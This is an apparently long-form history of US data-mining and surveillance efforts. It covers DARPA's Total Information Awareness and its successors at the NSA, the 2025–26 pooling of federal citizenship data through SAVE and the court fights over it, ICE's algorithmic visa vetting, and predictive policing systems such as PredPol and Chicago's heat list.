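After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Total Information Awareness (TIA), a program to build software that would search people's travel, shopping and telephone records for terrorists whom nobody yet suspected. Computer scientists warned Congress that the program would probably fail and would wrongly flag many innocent people. Congress cut off its funding in September 2003, but much of the work continued under new names at the National Security Agency (NSA).

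### Searching for the traces of a plot

The idea came largely from John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser and later worked on early-warning software for a DARPA contractor. In October 2001 he pitched it to DARPA's director as "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 and put Poindexter in charge.

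The hijackers had taken flying lessons, paid cash for one-way tickets, received money from abroad and telephoned one another. Each act was legal by itself, but Poindexter thought that together they made a signature a computer could pick out. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes how the search would go:

1. A "red team" of experienced analysts imagines an attack and works out what the attackers would have to do first, such as visiting the target, paying for training or buying materials for a bomb.
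2. The team turns those steps into a pattern of transactions.
3. Intelligence analysts look for the pattern in the databases that the law allows them to search.
4. Software links any matches to other people, places and events, and analysts from several agencies meet online to argue over competing explanations.
5. Officials receive the rival explanations, along with options for preventing the attack.

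DARPA insisted that it was looking only for patterns that matched a predicted attack, not for unusual behaviour. The distinction was sensible because plenty of harmless people behave unusually. DARPA wanted a set of patterns covering at least 90% of known foreign terrorist attacks. But even a set that covered every past attack could match far more harmless people, such as travellers and chemistry teachers, than terrorists.

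Strictly speaking, TIA was the project meant to combine the office's other work. The office ran sixteen research efforts, including automatic translation, recognising people at a distance by their face or walk, and a database project called Genisys, whose schedule called for "virtually centralized databases with no practical size limit". DARPA asked for $137.5 million for all of them in 2003.

Privacy tools were a separate strand of research that received $3.9 million that year, about 3% of the total. An analyst would see that a pattern existed but would need further permission to see names, and the software would keep an unalterable record of every search. Researchers at PARC, a California laboratory, worked on a "privacy appliance" that would sit between the analyst and a private company's data, outside the government's control.

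DARPA defended the program as research. It said it tested its tools only on invented data and on intelligence that agencies already held lawfully, and that any agency wanting to use them in real operations would first need a legal review. It also argued that analysts could not read everything the government collected and that separate computer systems kept related facts apart. Nine military and intelligence organisations had joined an experimental network by May 2003. Some used it to study interviews with detainees, and Poindexter's deputy, Robert Popp, said the software showed interrogators connections they had missed.

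DARPA also acknowledged that it had only begun testing whether its tools could find a few suspicious transactions among vast numbers of innocent ones, and that it had no results to report on false alarms. More fundamentally, the tools' accuracy was hard to measure because an agency searching for secret plots seldom finds out how many it missed, whereas a card company learns which charges were fraudulent when customers complain. DARPA therefore planned to measure other things, such as how many documents the system took in and how much time it left analysts for thinking. Those figures could show that analysts found the software useful, but not that it found terrorists.

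### The computer scientists' letter

On 23 January 2003 the US public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society with more than 70,000 members, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The ACM committee's co-chairs, Eugene Spafford and Barbara Simons, signed the letter. Simons helped write the report against the SERVE voting system a year later. The letter asked for a rigorous independent review of the program, including whether it was technically feasible, though a mailing list circulated it under the stronger heading *Congress should stop Total Information Awareness* (2003).

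Spafford and Simons began with the security of the data. They argued that a collection of financial, medical, telephone and travel records would attract criminals and terrorists. Insiders could also misuse it, because tens of thousands of system administrators, police and intelligence staff would have access. The records would be safe only if all of these people were honest, which no technology could guarantee.

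A government-wide collection of personal data also created a risk of identity theft, which bank regulators estimated was already happening half a million times a year. One help-desk employee had recently stolen and sold the personal details of more than 30,000 people over three years. A terrorist group with access to the collection could do much more harm, because its members could pose as trusted citizens with security clearances. Stolen identities would also fill the data with false trails.

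To estimate false positives, the letter assumed a system that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of records, a rate its signatories thought unachievably low. By its estimate, checking everybody once a month could still wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. That is roughly right as a count of flags, since 0.1% of about 290 million people is 290,000 a month. But the same people might be flagged repeatedly, so the number of different people could be much lower. Even 290,000 innocent suspects would far exceed any plausible number of terrorists.

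Spafford and Simons also warned in the letter that terrorists would adapt by trying to look statistically normal, while law-abiding people might stop doing legal things for fear of being labeled. Foreign companies might avoid American online services if Washington could read their customers' records. On the privacy research, they thought it misleading to suggest that software could protect people's privacy from a surveillance system. They supported data mining research in general, but wanted the government to repair the systems it already had. The federal firearms bureau's computer, for example, had failed to link bullets from three sniper shootings in September 2002.

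Some of the letter's objections did not apply to DARPA's actual plan. DARPA had not proposed to score every American monthly, and a search for a narrow pattern would flag fewer people than the letter assumed. DARPA's promise of repeated checks also partly answered the objection about false positives. But none of this answered the security objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate search, because the search would still need the data in one place or within easy reach.

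Belasco's briefing of March 2003 brought the same arithmetic to Congress. In its example, which came out of discussions with an ACM member, investigators check 200 people for each terrorist. The example assumed 5,000 terrorists, which matched an FBI estimate that the government had already dropped as too high. Experts thought hundreds more likely. With 500 terrorists and the same error rates, investigators would have to check 2,000 people for each one they found. Belasco added that time would be short if an attack seemed imminent, and noted the worry that investigators under such pressure might violate people's rights.

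### How Congress ended it

The press had reported on and criticized TIA well before the scientists wrote. The New York Times reported on the program on 9 November 2002, and five days later its columnist William Safire attacked it under the headline "You Are a Suspect". According to the chronology in EPIC's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)*, three senators acted against the program in mid-January, with a bill, a call for hearings and demands for information. The Senate then adopted an amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, within about a day of the ACM letter.

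The amendment became part of Public Law 108-7 in February. It gave the administration 90 days to report on TIA's cost, likely effectiveness and effect on civil liberties. Without a report, funding would stop unless the president certified that stopping it would endanger national security. The Pentagon could not deploy any part of TIA, or hand it to another agency, without specific approval from Congress. The law made exceptions for military operations overseas and foreign intelligence work against non-Americans.

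DARPA delivered the report on 20 May and changed the program's name to Terrorism Information Awareness. It said the old name had given some people the impression that it planned to keep dossiers on citizens. EPIC headlined its note on the change "Name Changed. Problem Solved." According to the ACLU, the Pentagon believed Wyden's limits would expire at the end of the fiscal year, which gave opponents a reason to want permanent ones.

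In July the Senate voted unanimously for a defence spending bill that barred funding for TIA research. *Congress Kills TIA Program* (Mark, 2003) reports that the House preferred to cut TIA but let research on data mining, privacy and security continue. At the end of the month, Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan exposed a plan in Poindexter's office for an online market in which people could bet on terrorist attacks. The Pentagon scrapped the market at once and Poindexter resigned. In September negotiators from the two houses chose the Senate's version and ordered the office to close immediately. The Senate passed the final bill by 95 to 0. DARPA kept four of the office's projects, the largest of which was automatic translation.

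The ACM letter can't have done much to produce the January amendment, because senators adopted it at almost the moment the letter arrived. The letter could have influenced the votes in July and September, but nobody seems to have said that it did. Wyden's stated reason for ending the program was civil liberties. Senators did have technical doubts, since the amendment required an assessment of whether TIA would work, but those doubts could have come from the newspapers, which since December had been quoting critics who thought the program impractical.

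Other pressures were much stronger. A court had convicted Poindexter of several felonies in 1990 over the Iran-Contra affair, the secret sale of missiles to Iran to fund Nicaraguan rebels. An appeals court had overturned the convictions, but Safire reminded readers of the scandal. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then barred Poindexter from speaking in public, so the program lost its main advocate. The program's name sounded threatening, and its logo showed an eye on top of a pyramid looking at the globe, with a Latin motto that the law professor Daniel Solove, on the website TeachPrivacy, translates as "knowledge is power".

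The opposition also came from both parties. The ACLU and eight other organisations, including the American Conservative Union, the Eagle Forum and Americans for Tax Reform, signed the *Coalition Letter to Key Members of Congress*. They asked how error rates would affect innocent people, but mostly objected to the government reading Americans' bank and medical records at all. The betting market helped the opposition less than its notoriety suggests. Wyden told Government Executive that it gave him extra incentive, but the Senate had already voted two weeks before the story broke.

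TIA would probably have survived 2003 if it had used the same software but had a dull name and an unknown director. Many other programs did survive. In May 2004 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found almost 200 data mining projects running or planned in federal agencies. The scientists' letter made opposition to TIA more respectable, but Congress banned the program mainly because it alarmed people.

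Some people thought Congress had overreacted. Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) quotes the lawyer Stewart Baker, who thought the country would need technology like TIA and pointed out that Poindexter was the only person to lose a job over the September 11 attacks. In December 2003, the Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the technology could prove valuable against terrorism. The audit did not find that DARPA had violated anyone's privacy, but it faulted the agency for not assessing privacy risks early on.

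### The exception

The ban covered TIA under either name, all its components and "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government, so renaming the program would not have got round it. But the *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (Congressional Record, 2003) shows that the same section authorised "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence about terrorism. A classified annex described the program for these tools, and the intelligence budget paid for it. Agencies could use the tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens.

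Reporters described this clause that week, and Wyden defended it, saying it would not allow spying on law-abiding Americans at home. But the annex was secret, so outsiders could not tell that the authorised program was largely TIA.

By the end of 2003, TIA had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research unit at NSA headquarters. The core system that would have joined the tools became "Basketball", and Genoa II, a project that helped analysts anticipate attacks, became "Topsail" (Schneier, 2006, *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*). *TIA Lives On*, a 2006 article in National Journal, found that Basketball had full funding until at least September 2004 and that an official document described it in exactly the same words as the original TIA contract. The experimental network also got a new name, and by December 2004 the NSA had at least 15 connections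 to it.

TIA therefore counts as replaced in this history. The replacement was worse in one respect, because the NSA unit dropped the research on privacy protection and the permanent record of searches, which had been DARPA's answer to its critics. The work at PARC stopped too. It is not known whether the tools then helped the NSA's secret surveillance of calls into and out of the United States. Popp thought it plausible but did not know. Two former officials told Government Executive that NSA researchers had earlier tried some TIA tools on their own data and that the tools had crashed under the volume, so they failed before accuracy became an issue.

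Airline screening changed names in much the same way. The government cancelled CAPPS II, a system for checking passengers before they flew, and replaced it with Secure Flight, according to a Congressional Research Service report (2006).

### The verdict of 2008

Five years after the ban, the National Research Council reviewed the use of data mining against terrorists. In an appendix on TIA, it concluded that Congress's ban had pushed this work out of public view, ended funding for privacy research and weakened the public debate. It also quoted the legal scholar K. A. Taipale, who thought the end of TIA would probably prove "a pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties.

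Secret work was also under way before the ban. In September 2002, while TIA was public and fully funded, an NSA unit awarded $64 million in contracts for a similar project, and at least six TIA contractors worked on it. Continuing TIA would therefore not have kept all such work public.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) largely supported the computer scientists on the central technical question. It judged that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Like Belasco, the committee considered detecting card fraud a much easier problem. It also explained how linking databases multiplies mistakes. The combined file tends to be about as reliable as its worst source, and a bad match can merge two people's histories.

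The committee was less critical of the method that DARPA had described in its 2003 report. Searching for patterns that analysts had reason to connect with terrorism might help investigators decide where to look, and might force terrorists to give up proven methods for untried ones, whereas searching for any unusual pattern would overwhelm investigators with false leads. DARPA's insistence that it was not looking for the merely unusual was therefore technically important, and the ACM letter did not address this distinction. The committee's condition was that nobody should be arrested, searched or deprived of rights solely because of what the software found.

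It also agreed with the scientists about privacy tools, concluding that strong controls could do a lot, but that no system could examine everyone's records and expose only the guilty without a near-perfect profile of a terrorist. It found little evidence that the government had effectively evaluated its existing programs. It recommended testing every such program before use and at intervals afterwards, and using invented data during research.

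### Pooling federal records since 2025

The argument about linking databases returned in 2025. On 20 March President Trump signed an order against "information silos" that told agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records. In 2003 DARPA had made much the same complaint about separate systems. Another order that month told the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration to help states find people on the voter rolls who were not entitled to vote. Privacy Security Academy's *Data DOGE Danger* (2026) lists both orders and a third, of 31 March 2026, for federal lists of the citizens in each state.

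The main tool was SAVE, a system that agencies had used to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. The administration added Social Security data and records of citizens born in the United States. SAVE is much simpler than TIA. It looks up information about a named person and does not predict anything, so most of the 2003 objections about terrorist patterns do not apply to it.

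The objection about insiders does apply. In August 2025 Charles Borges, who had been chief data officer of the Social Security Administration until then, alleged that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, had copied a database on hundreds of millions of Americans to an outside company's cloud server with little oversight. DOGE denied it at the time, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of the administration. The alleged copying is close to the danger Spafford and Simons described, in which people with legitimate access move the data somewhere less safe.

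The other problem is accuracy. When very few registered voters are non-citizens, even a small error rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state checks 5 million registered voters, of whom 500 are not citizens, and the records are wrong about one citizen in 200, perhaps because they predate the person's naturalisation. The system flags the 500 and also about 25,000 citizens, so only 2% of its flags are correct. Zeale's *Court blocks federal citizenship database used to verify voter eligibility* reports a federal judge's finding that some states had used inaccurate data from the system to remove eligible voters from the rolls. A state would do much less damage if it asked flagged voters for proof and gave them plenty of time to respond before removing them.

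In 2003 opponents of Total Information Awareness (TIA) could remove it from a spending bill because it was a named program. The Trump administration's consolidation of personal data started with presidential orders to existing agencies, so its opponents went to court. The League of Women Voters led a class action in 2025 claiming that the government had merged the data without the safeguards required by the Privacy Act and other laws, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration accused of creating illegal citizenship database*. EPIC, which had fought TIA, joined the legal battle and called a database of every citizen a "Big Brother" scenario. CREW's *The Trump admin wants to put your private data in one place* reports that the administration had sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for refusing to hand over their voter rolls.

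On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ordered DOGE and several agencies to stop centralising citizens' data. She found that the new SAVE violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the law on how agencies make decisions (Bloomberg Law, *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach*, 2026). An appeals court left the order in place in early September. *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders* (Smith 2026), published on a conservative legal site, gives the best version of the government's case, made by Judge Gregory Katsas. He argued that SAVE was returning information about people the states had already identified, and was not giving the states anyone's Social Security number. That answers part of the privacy complaint, but a wrong answer about a voter the state has already named can still keep that person from voting.

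On 25 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* that the Supreme Court had let the administration use the system after all.

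## Algorithmic "extreme vetting" of visa holders, 2017 to 2026

In June 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which investigates and deports people who break immigration law, asked software companies for a system that would estimate each visa applicant's probability of becoming a "positively contributing member of society" and predict whether the applicant "intends to commit criminal or terrorist acts" after arriving. These questions are much vaguer than whether a named person is a citizen, which officials check in the SAVE database and which has a right answer even when the records are wrong. That November, 54 computer scientists, engineers and other experts told the government that no software could make these predictions. Six months later ICE dropped its request for machine learning and decided to pay people to read social media posts instead.

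### What ICE asked for

Both phrases came from President Trump's first travel ban, the executive order of January 2017, which told officials to build a screening process around them. ICE called its version the Extreme Vetting Initiative. In July it held two days of meetings near Washington for companies. IBM, Deloitte, Booz Allen Hamilton and LexisNexis sent people, according to the sign-in sheets in The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's "Extreme Vetting" Program* (2017).

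ICE had more work than it could handle. One of its units reviewed over a million leads a year about foreigners who might have broken the terms of their visas, and sent about 8,400 cases to field offices. ICE's requirements called for a contractor to supply at least 10,000 leads a year and to follow visa holders' public posts from the day they applied until they left the country. This monitoring would build on a pilot that had begun in August 2016 with visitors from "countries of concern".

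These jobs varied widely in difficulty. Whether someone has overstayed is a matter of dates, and if an analyst finds a current address on Facebook, an agent can check it in person. But nobody can check a forecast that a student will contribute to the national interest. *ICE Backs Down on "Extreme Vetting" Automated Social Media Scanning*, by the watchdog group POGO, objected that the target of 10,000 would tempt the contractor to lower its standards until it had found enough threats. That is a fair worry about any quota, but ICE required only "investigative leads", and a unit that already sent out 8,400 cases a year could nearly have met the target without predicting anybody's intentions.

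Among supporters, Claude Arnold, a former ICE agent, argued that public social media posts mattered more because countries such as Iraq and Syria gave American officials little intelligence about possible terrorists. Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton professor with ties to the data company Giant Oak, thought some designs could be fairer and faster than the existing process, according to Causes' *ICE's 'Extreme Vetting' Software Worries Tech Experts*.

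ICE was also confident about the law. A contractor asked whether the agency knew that the American Civil Liberties Union had shut down a similar FBI effort. ICE replied that a program aimed at non-citizens was less likely to face such obstacles, and added, "We will continue to do it until someone says that we can't."

### The pilots that nobody could grade

The government had begun screening immigrants' social media before Trump took office. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent agency, to check visa applicants' accounts for links to terrorism. The department started several pilot programs. Its inspector general reviewed them in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017), published four months before ICE's request.

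In one pilot, refugee applicants volunteered their user names, and the immigration service ran them through a tool from DARPA, the agency behind Total Information Awareness. The tool sometimes found accounts that belonged to other people, so officers had to check the matches by hand. The service decided that the tool was not viable and that manual review was better at finding accounts, but it had never set a standard for how accurate the matches needed to be. Another pilot had no benchmark for how many applicants needed to have accounts for the results to be useful, although it counted those who did. ICE had at least chosen some things to measure in its own pilot, but it had no plan for using the measurements to judge whether the pilot worked.

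*The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma 2019) describes the review as evidence that the pilots were largely unsuccessful. The inspector general made a more basic complaint, that the agencies had not decided how to define success and so could not know whether they had achieved it. The department accepted the criticism and told the inspector general that when the work began, neither the government nor private companies had been able to screen social media on a large scale.

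### The experts' letter

The 54 experts wrote to the Department of Homeland Security on 16 November 2017. According to FedScoop, their main objection was that, as far as they knew, neither the government nor anyone else had defined the qualities ICE wanted to measure. A machine-learning filter of this kind learns from labeled examples, as a spam filter learns from messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam. Training a filter for good immigrants would require a large file of past immigrants, each correctly marked as a contributor or not, and no such file exists.

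A company with a contract to fulfil would still have to produce a score, so it would use something it could measure. The experts warned, in a passage quoted by Government Executive, that any algorithm would depend on proxies that "may bear little or no relationship to the characteristics of interest". One of their examples was income. A system that treated pay as a measure of contribution would rate a home carer below a casino executive. Another was a Facebook post criticising American foreign policy, which a developer might count as a sign of danger. Choosing a proxy would be a political decision, but officials and applicants would see only the score.

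The experts also objected that terrorism is far too rare to predict in this way, as the National Research Council had concluded in 2008 about searches of personal records. Because attackers are so rare, almost every flag would be a false alarm. To support this, the letter cited a Cato Institute estimate that an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack on US soil was 1 in 3.6 million a year. That figure measures the danger to victims, but the argument depends on the share of visitors who are attackers. A later Cato count comes closer. *Feds Use 'Border Security' To Justify Social Media Surveillance* (Tuccille, 2024) quotes its finding that, of 531 people convicted of terrorism offences or killed while committing one since the September 11 attacks, at most 13 had entered because the new vetting system failed. Those 13, fewer than one a year, are the relevant group because they are the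 only ones better vetting could have stopped.

A supporter could argue that a large number of false alarms is worth accepting because one attacker may kill many people. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who signed the letter, had said in August that any such system requires someone to "choose a ratio" of innocent people kept out to dangerous people let in, but ICE had not published one.

The objections did not apply equally to everything ICE wanted. Ordinary crime has a legal definition, produces conviction records, and is much more common than terrorism, so a model of it would have had data to learn from, though it would have inherited any bias in the police records. The case against scoring a person's contribution to society was much stronger, because better data could not have helped.

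### Pressure on the government and on IBM

More than 50 civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to the department on the same day. Their letter, reproduced in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Coalition Letter to DHS Opposing Extreme Vetting Initiative*, called the plan a threat to free speech and civil rights and asked the department to abandon it. Even if the department had answered the experts by promising a more accurate system, it would still have had to answer the groups, who objected to the monitoring itself.

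Groups including CREDO, Daily Kos and Color of Change also organised a petition urging IBM, a likely supplier, to stay away from the program, according to a Reuters story in Fortune (2017). One critic accused the company of expressing support for "Dreamers", immigrants who had come to the country as children, while considering a platform that would make it easier to deport them. IBM's head of government affairs had already written that it was "premature to speculate" about a bid, and that the company would not work on anything that conflicted with its opposition to discrimination.

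ProPublica's *Extreme digital vetting of visitors to the U.S. moves forward* (2017) reported that on the day of the letters, ICE officials told other technology companies at a conference in Virginia what they still hoped to buy. They had renamed the program Visa Lifecycle Vetting. Louis Rodi, a senior ICE official, asked for a tool with "risk-based matrices" to predict which visa holders were dangerous, followed by continuous monitoring of those people's posts. According to Truthout's reprint of the report, *Extreme Digital Vetting of Visitors to the US Moves Forward*, Rodi acknowledged that ICE's existing monitoring had never found anything on social media alone that would have stopped someone from getting a visa, though he thought that might change one day.

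### May 2018

In May 2018 ICE dropped the requirement for machine learning and other automated prediction. Its officials said the program had "shifted from a technology-based contract to a labor contract". About 180 people would read the public posts of some 10,000 visitors whom ICE had already judged to be high-risk. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that ICE had "agreed with us" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program*, 2018).

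According to Sharma, ICE neither cited nor acknowledged its critics. It said it could find no "out of the box" product able to do the monitoring it wanted. In August it gave the work to General Dynamics, in a contract worth $113 million according to Washington Technology's *ManTech protests General Dynamics win of controversial DHS-ICE contract* (2018).

ICE narrowed the program, dropping its most ambitious technical part but keeping its function. POGO called this a significant victory, but EFF, which sued for the contract records in 2022, concluded that the only real change seemed to be the name. The documents EFF obtained put the award at about $101 million and show that ICE still wanted contractors to search blogs, news and social media for "derogatory information". EFF lawyer Aaron Mackey told 48 Hills (2025) that the program still seemed to use some automated tool to collect social media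 feeds.

Both views are partly right. The monitoring continued, and so did its effect on what visitors felt free to write. But collecting posts for an analyst is a much more modest use of software than scoring a person's future worth. The reliance on human analysts also limited the program's reach. With 180 analysts and 10,000 visitors, each analyst would follow about 56 people. Monitoring a million visitors that closely would take 18,000 analysts.

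### Did the letter cause the change?

The letter came before the decision, and ICE's stated reason overlapped with the experts' argument that the necessary technology did not exist. But ICE had its own grounds for that view. Homeland Security Investigations' *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 19, 2017* (2017), a record of the agency's answers to companies, shows that four months before the letter, officials already thought there "probably isn't a single company or product that meets all our needs". They described funding as a key issue and wanted products that companies could deliver in weeks or months. Their existing contracts for this work paid mostly for analysts. ICE hoped to sign a contract by September 2018, and that deadline made a labour contract the easy choice.

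That explanation is incomplete, because ICE had not given up on software in the summer of 2017. Rodi was still asking for predictive tools that November. In an internal email that EFF obtained, an ICE official wrote that after the July meeting there had been "significant pushback" from several directions, including Congress, and that "as a result" the agency changed its strategy around May 2018.

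This email is unusually direct evidence, because the official was writing to colleagues and officials rarely admit such a thing in public. It still has weaknesses. The official wrote it long after the decision, while discussing a lawsuit that documentary film-makers filed in December 2019. The official also dated the change of name to May 2018, although ICE was using the new name by November 2017, and the email does not mention the scientists.

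The experts probably did influence Congress. In March 2018 the Congressional Black Caucus asked the department to stop the program, mainly because of its likely effect on minorities (Just Security, *DHS' Constant Vetting Initiative*). On 6 April three senior Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee sent their own letter. They called ICE's methods unreliable and untested, and cited the opposition of more than 50 technology experts (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Thompson, Vela, Rice*, 2018). Democrats were then in the minority and could not have cut off funding by themselves. But they could make the program embarrassing, and the experts' objections made it easier for them to call it useless as well as unfair.

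There is little sign that the letter deterred contractors. IBM had been noncommittal before the letter appeared. ManTech, a large defence contractor, unsuccessfully challenged the award to General Dynamics. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook would not cooperate with ICE on extreme vetting, but ICE planned to use public posts, which it could read without the company's help.

Without the objections, ICE would probably still have hired analysts, because it already relied on them and had no product to buy. But it would probably have kept its requirement for predictive software and asked General Dynamics to develop some. The letter was one of several pressures that led ICE to drop that requirement. ICE's public explanation was that no suitable software was available, which conceded nothing about the idea itself and left the agency free to return to it once a product existed.

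### The return of automated screening

The Biden administration kept the human program it inherited, and in September 2024 ICE gave General Dynamics another order for "Visa Lifecycle Support Services", worth up to $37.4 million over nearly five years, according to the contract database HigherGov.

The government returned to automated vetting in March 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio started "Catch and Revoke". The program used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that the State Department could cancel their visas. *Trump's Social Media Surveillance* (Molnar, 2025) called it social scoring under another name. EFF's *Social Media Surveillance* reports that the department also began to require student visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Labour unions have challenged the monitoring in court.

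The new effort was much wider than the old one. Brennan Center's *The Government's Growing Trove of Social Media Data* (2025) describes a proposal to collect the account names of travellers, visa holders and their US citizen contacts. In December 2025 the government proposed to collect social media details from visitors who do not need a visa, such as most Western European tourists (Biometric Update's *The new architecture of American entry screening*). That month the immigration service also announced a central vetting centre that would combine AI with information from police and intelligence agencies. Mayer Brown's *How AI Is Reshaping US Immigration Strategy and Compliance* (2025) presents the centre to employers as part of a push against fraud.

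ICE could now buy the kind of software it had failed to find in 2018. In September 2025 it paid about $5.7 million for licences to Zignal Labs software, which uses machine learning to collect and sort social media posts on a very large scale. In January 2026 it asked companies how commercial "Big Data and Ad Tech" could support its investigations, according to a Politico report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

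There is little evidence about the results. Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026), a law firm's alert to employers, links AI in immigration processing to more denials and erroneous rejections. The firm sees many cases, but the administration had also told officers to be stricter, which would raise denials with or without software. The government has not published the error rates that would show whether the software contributed.

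### Do better language models answer the objections of 2017?

Today's language models have almost completely overcome one technical objection, that AI misreads context. In 2018 POGO could say that AI systems were "incredibly bad" at context and failed on slang, sarcasm and translation. Current models handle all three well in many languages, and can generate explanations of how they interpreted a post. An agency that compared them with overworked analysts might find the models more accurate and consistent, as Shapiro suggested in 2017 that some designs could be.

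Language models also change the objection about training data, though in a less helpful way. An official can now ask a model whether a person is likely to contribute to society and get a fluent answer, without first collecting thousands of labelled records of immigrants. But without a record of who did contribute, no one can check whether the answer is any good. The missing labels, which were an obstacle to building the system in 2017, are now an obstacle only to testing it, and an agency in a hurry may not notice that they are missing.

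People still have to supply the definition. A model can apply a written rule to millions of accounts, and writing the rule down has some benefit because a court or an inspector can read it. But the rule can easily be bad. Officials looking for support for Hamas must decide how to treat a photograph from a protest, a shared news report or a furious post about Israeli bombing. If any of those counts as support, criticism of a foreign government, or of American policy towards it, becomes the measure of danger, which is very close to the proxy that the 54 experts had imagined.

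Searching for opinions avoids the rarity problem because many students have strong views about Gaza, and software may identify those views quite accurately. The objection is then mostly one of principle, about whether the government may punish lawful speech. A more accurate model makes things worse for the people who hold those views.

If the aim is to prevent attacks, better models have hardly changed the problem. Suppose ICE monitors 10 million visa holders, ten of whom plan an attack, and its model never misreads a post. If half of the attackers and one in 10,000 of the others post something alarming, the model flags five attackers and about 1,000 harmless people, who may be joking, quoting or very angry. Models that read posts more accurately remove some false alarms, but these remain because most people who write alarming things never act on them.

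A thousand cases is a workable number if each one leads to a careful interview, and a defender of the system could fairly call that a success, but it would be disastrous if each one led to a cancelled visa. The five attackers who posted nothing would pass in either case, and others could pass by learning which posts to delete. *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports strong border security, made a similar point about terrorists who give officials an incomplete list of accounts. The rule that students must make their accounts public has no effect on accounts the government doesn't know about.

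Following the inspector general's 2017 advice would still be the easiest way to learn whether the vetting software works. An agency could write down in advance what the software should find, run it on old cases with known outcomes, and compare its mistakes with those of human officers. Language models have made that test easy to run for identity matching, forged documents and overstays, where the right answer eventually becomes known.

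## Predictive policing: adoption and rollback, 2010 to 2026

From about 2010, American police forces began using software to forecast crimes such as car break-ins, and some also scored people by how likely they were to shoot someone or get shot. A forecast of car break-ins is much easier to check than a forecast of whether a visa holder will contribute to society, because police usually hear about a break-in within a day or so. Statisticians objected that the software predicted what police would record rather than crime itself. By the end of 2020 Los Angeles and Chicago had dropped their best-known systems, but the reasons they gave had little to do with the statisticians, and the leading product's technology passed to another company.

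### Forecasting places and scoring people

PredPol, the best-known product, forecast places. Two of its founders, the mathematician George Mohler and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. One burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while, perhaps because the burglar comes back. As Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) explain in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, the software divides a city into squares 150 metres across and estimates the rate of crime in each one:

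λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime, at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω sets how fast the increase fades. If a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 a day, a burglary raises the next day's rate to about 0.028, nearly triple the background rate, and almost all of the increase is gone a month later.

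Every day the software ranked the squares, and officers got a map of the top twenty for their shift. A patrol officer may have an hour or two free between emergency calls, and commanders hoped to use that time better without hiring anyone. Mohler and colleagues estimated the benefit across Los Angeles at about $17 million a year, though that figure included victims' losses, which do not come out of a police budget. Santa Cruz, California, tried the software in 2011, and Time magazine named it one of the year's best inventions, according to Catalyst's *Cities Should Look At Los Angeles’ History of Big Data Policing*. Los Angeles began using it that November.

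Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which became known as the "heat list", scored people. The first version, from 2013, counted how often the people arrested with someone, or people arrested with them, had later become homicide victims. Researchers had found that murder victims cluster in such networks. The police put 426 people on the list and left district commanders to decide what to do about them. A police commander came to the home of one of them, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

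The Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration program (LASER) scored individuals, and its designers compared it to a surgeon removing tumours. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General (2019) described the scoring in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*. Analysts gave a person five points each for belonging to a gang, being on parole or probation, having a prior handgun arrest, and having a violent crime on record. Each "quality" contact with the police in the past two years added one point. Each police area kept a list of its twelve highest scorers. The program also sent extra patrols to zones with a lot of gun crime.

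In practice, a quality contact meant an interview card that mentioned a gun. This was a weakness in the contact rule, because an officer could seek out a man for being on the list, stop him and raise the man's score by recording a connection with a gun, whether or not he had done anything.

### What the records leave out

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested how PredPol's published algorithm would behave on drug crime in Oakland, California. To measure drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. By this estimate, people used drugs at fairly similar rates all over Oakland, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with mostly poor, nonwhite residents as in the rest of the city.

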